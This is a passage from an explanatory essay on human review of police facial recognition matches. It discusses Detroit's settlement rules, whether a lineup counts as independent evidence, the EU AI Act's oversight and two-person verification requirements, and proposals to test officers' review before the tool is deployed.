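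Approval by several people was not new. The police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that it had introduced three sign-offs in a policy written after Williams's arrest. In August 2023, after a woman who was eight months pregnant said that police had wrongly charged her with carjacking, the police chief announced that officers would also need evidence from outside the technology. The settlement does not bar the second examiner from knowing the first one's answer, so the sign-offs may be less independent than they sound.

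The rule on other evidence is meant to stop a false match from leading to an arrest even when everyone who looked at the match thought it was correct. It therefore does not depend on reviewers getting better at comparing faces.

Such a rule does little if officers ignore it. The Washington Post found American departments making arrests on a match alone, and most of them were breaking their own policies. Detroit's officers face dismissal for violations, and the federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed a facial recognition match between 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The audit could matter even in closed cases because, as Williams's lawyer told ABC News, people who face both a match and a lineup identification often feel pressure to plead guilty.

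### Whether a lineup counts as independent evidence

A settlement in Detroit bars police from holding a lineup based on a facial recognition match unless they already have an independent and reliable reason to suspect the person. A match combined with a lineup identification cannot justify an arrest. Police also may not show a lineup to anyone who did not witness the crime, and the officer running it must not know who the suspect is.

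A Maryland law passed in 2024 requires additional, independently obtained evidence, which a detective might take to include a witness's choice from a lineup. The ACLU of Maryland urged the state police to state explicitly that lineups do not count, because the witness may repeat the software's mistake.

Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article from October 2026, proposes setting aside the name that the algorithm suggested and checking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. In Robert Dillon's case, this test would exclude both the match and the manager's lineup choice. Her statement that the culprit was a regular customer would remain, and it points away from Dillon.

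Witnesses can still provide independent evidence. If a victim tells police about a neck tattoo before anyone runs a search, and the matched man has that tattoo, the description is evidence beyond the resemblance between two faces. Detroit's policy lists eyewitness testimony, along with DNA and phone data, as a possible source of support.

The requirement lets some guilty people go. In the earlier worked example, reviewers correctly picked 240 culprits and wrongly picked 85 innocent people. If police arrested only those whose phone records placed them at the scene, they would spare about 83 of the innocent but leave 96 culprits free until other evidence turned up. For a shop theft, few people would accept 85 wrongful arrests to avoid leaving those culprits free. For a series of murders, the choice is harder, although police can watch or question a suspect without arresting him.

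### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias".

Awareness of automation bias only partly protected the students Skitka studied, so it is a modest goal. Much will depend on whether developers respond by adding an on-screen warning or by designing the system to change what people look at and when.

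The article sets a stricter requirement for remote biometric identification, which includes live and retrospective facial recognition. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, such as the software used at passport gates.

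The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Governments can therefore exempt the police, whose mistakes are among the most likely to lead to an innocent person being detained. The text also doesn't require the second person to decide without knowing the first one's answer, so two officers could comply even if one simply follows the other.

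The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

Article 5 of the Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Eurasia Review notes that it also forbids decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone if they are based only on the system's output. Western Australia's police have a similar rule that a live alert alone is not grounds for arrest. In their 2026 trial, eight of the first 209 alerts were wrong, or about one in 26, a much higher share than in London.

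### Whether to improve review or bar the tool

Some people who work on these safeguards would prefer that police not use facial recognition at all. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls any police use "deeply problematic" but recommends Detroit's rules to departments that insist on using it. This is practical, because a department that will use the software anyway does less harm with good rules. But good rules may also make the software easier to defend, as Green argues of human oversight generally. Green wants agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a tool.

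Police and community representatives have agreed on some limits to police use of AI. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports discussions of 13 uses of AI among 15 police, 11 community representatives and four academics in Britain. Every group that rated live facial recognition said that police should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. Every group that rated tools for predicting an individual's offending rejected them. The groups disagreed about tools for predicting who will become a victim, which three accepted under strict conditions and two rejected.

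Participants objected in principle to predicting whether a person would reoffend, so proof that officers reviewed the scores well would not have satisfied them. Their objections to facial recognition were more practical, and evidence about human review could answer some of them. The organisers invited people already working on racial bias in policing, so the results do not represent officers or the public as a whole.

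The best argument against barring a tool until human review is shown to work is that police seldom apply that standard to their other methods. Mistaken witnesses have contributed to hundreds of known wrongful convictions, but nobody proposes to stop interviewing witnesses. A ban also harms people, such as those later hurt by an attacker the tool could have identified.

But software is easier to test in advance than a witness is. A force can take old cases in which it knows the culprit, run the searches again, and count how many false matches its own officers accept and how many true ones they reject. It could randomly assign some officers to see the scores and others to judge the faces first. No suspect would be at risk, and the test might take only weeks. Because the test would be so easy, it is reasonable to expect a force to run it before using a new system to make arrests.

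Police forces often start using a tool without such tests. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites two American police departments that routinely used AI to analyse the sound from officers' body cameras, although nobody had assessed its accuracy. It also cites a randomised trial of software that drafts police reports from body-camera audio, which found that it saved no time. Controlled trials of police software are therefore possible, and they can show that a tool lacks the benefit it was bought for.

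A single test before launch would not be enough to show that human review works, because officers who know researchers are watching may check matches more carefully than they will after a year of correct ones. Mixing the faces of people known to be innocent into ordinary searches could show whether officers had become less careful. A force would also have to decide in advance how many false matches officers could accept before it stopped using the system, since it will be reluctant to set that limit once its detectives depend on the software.
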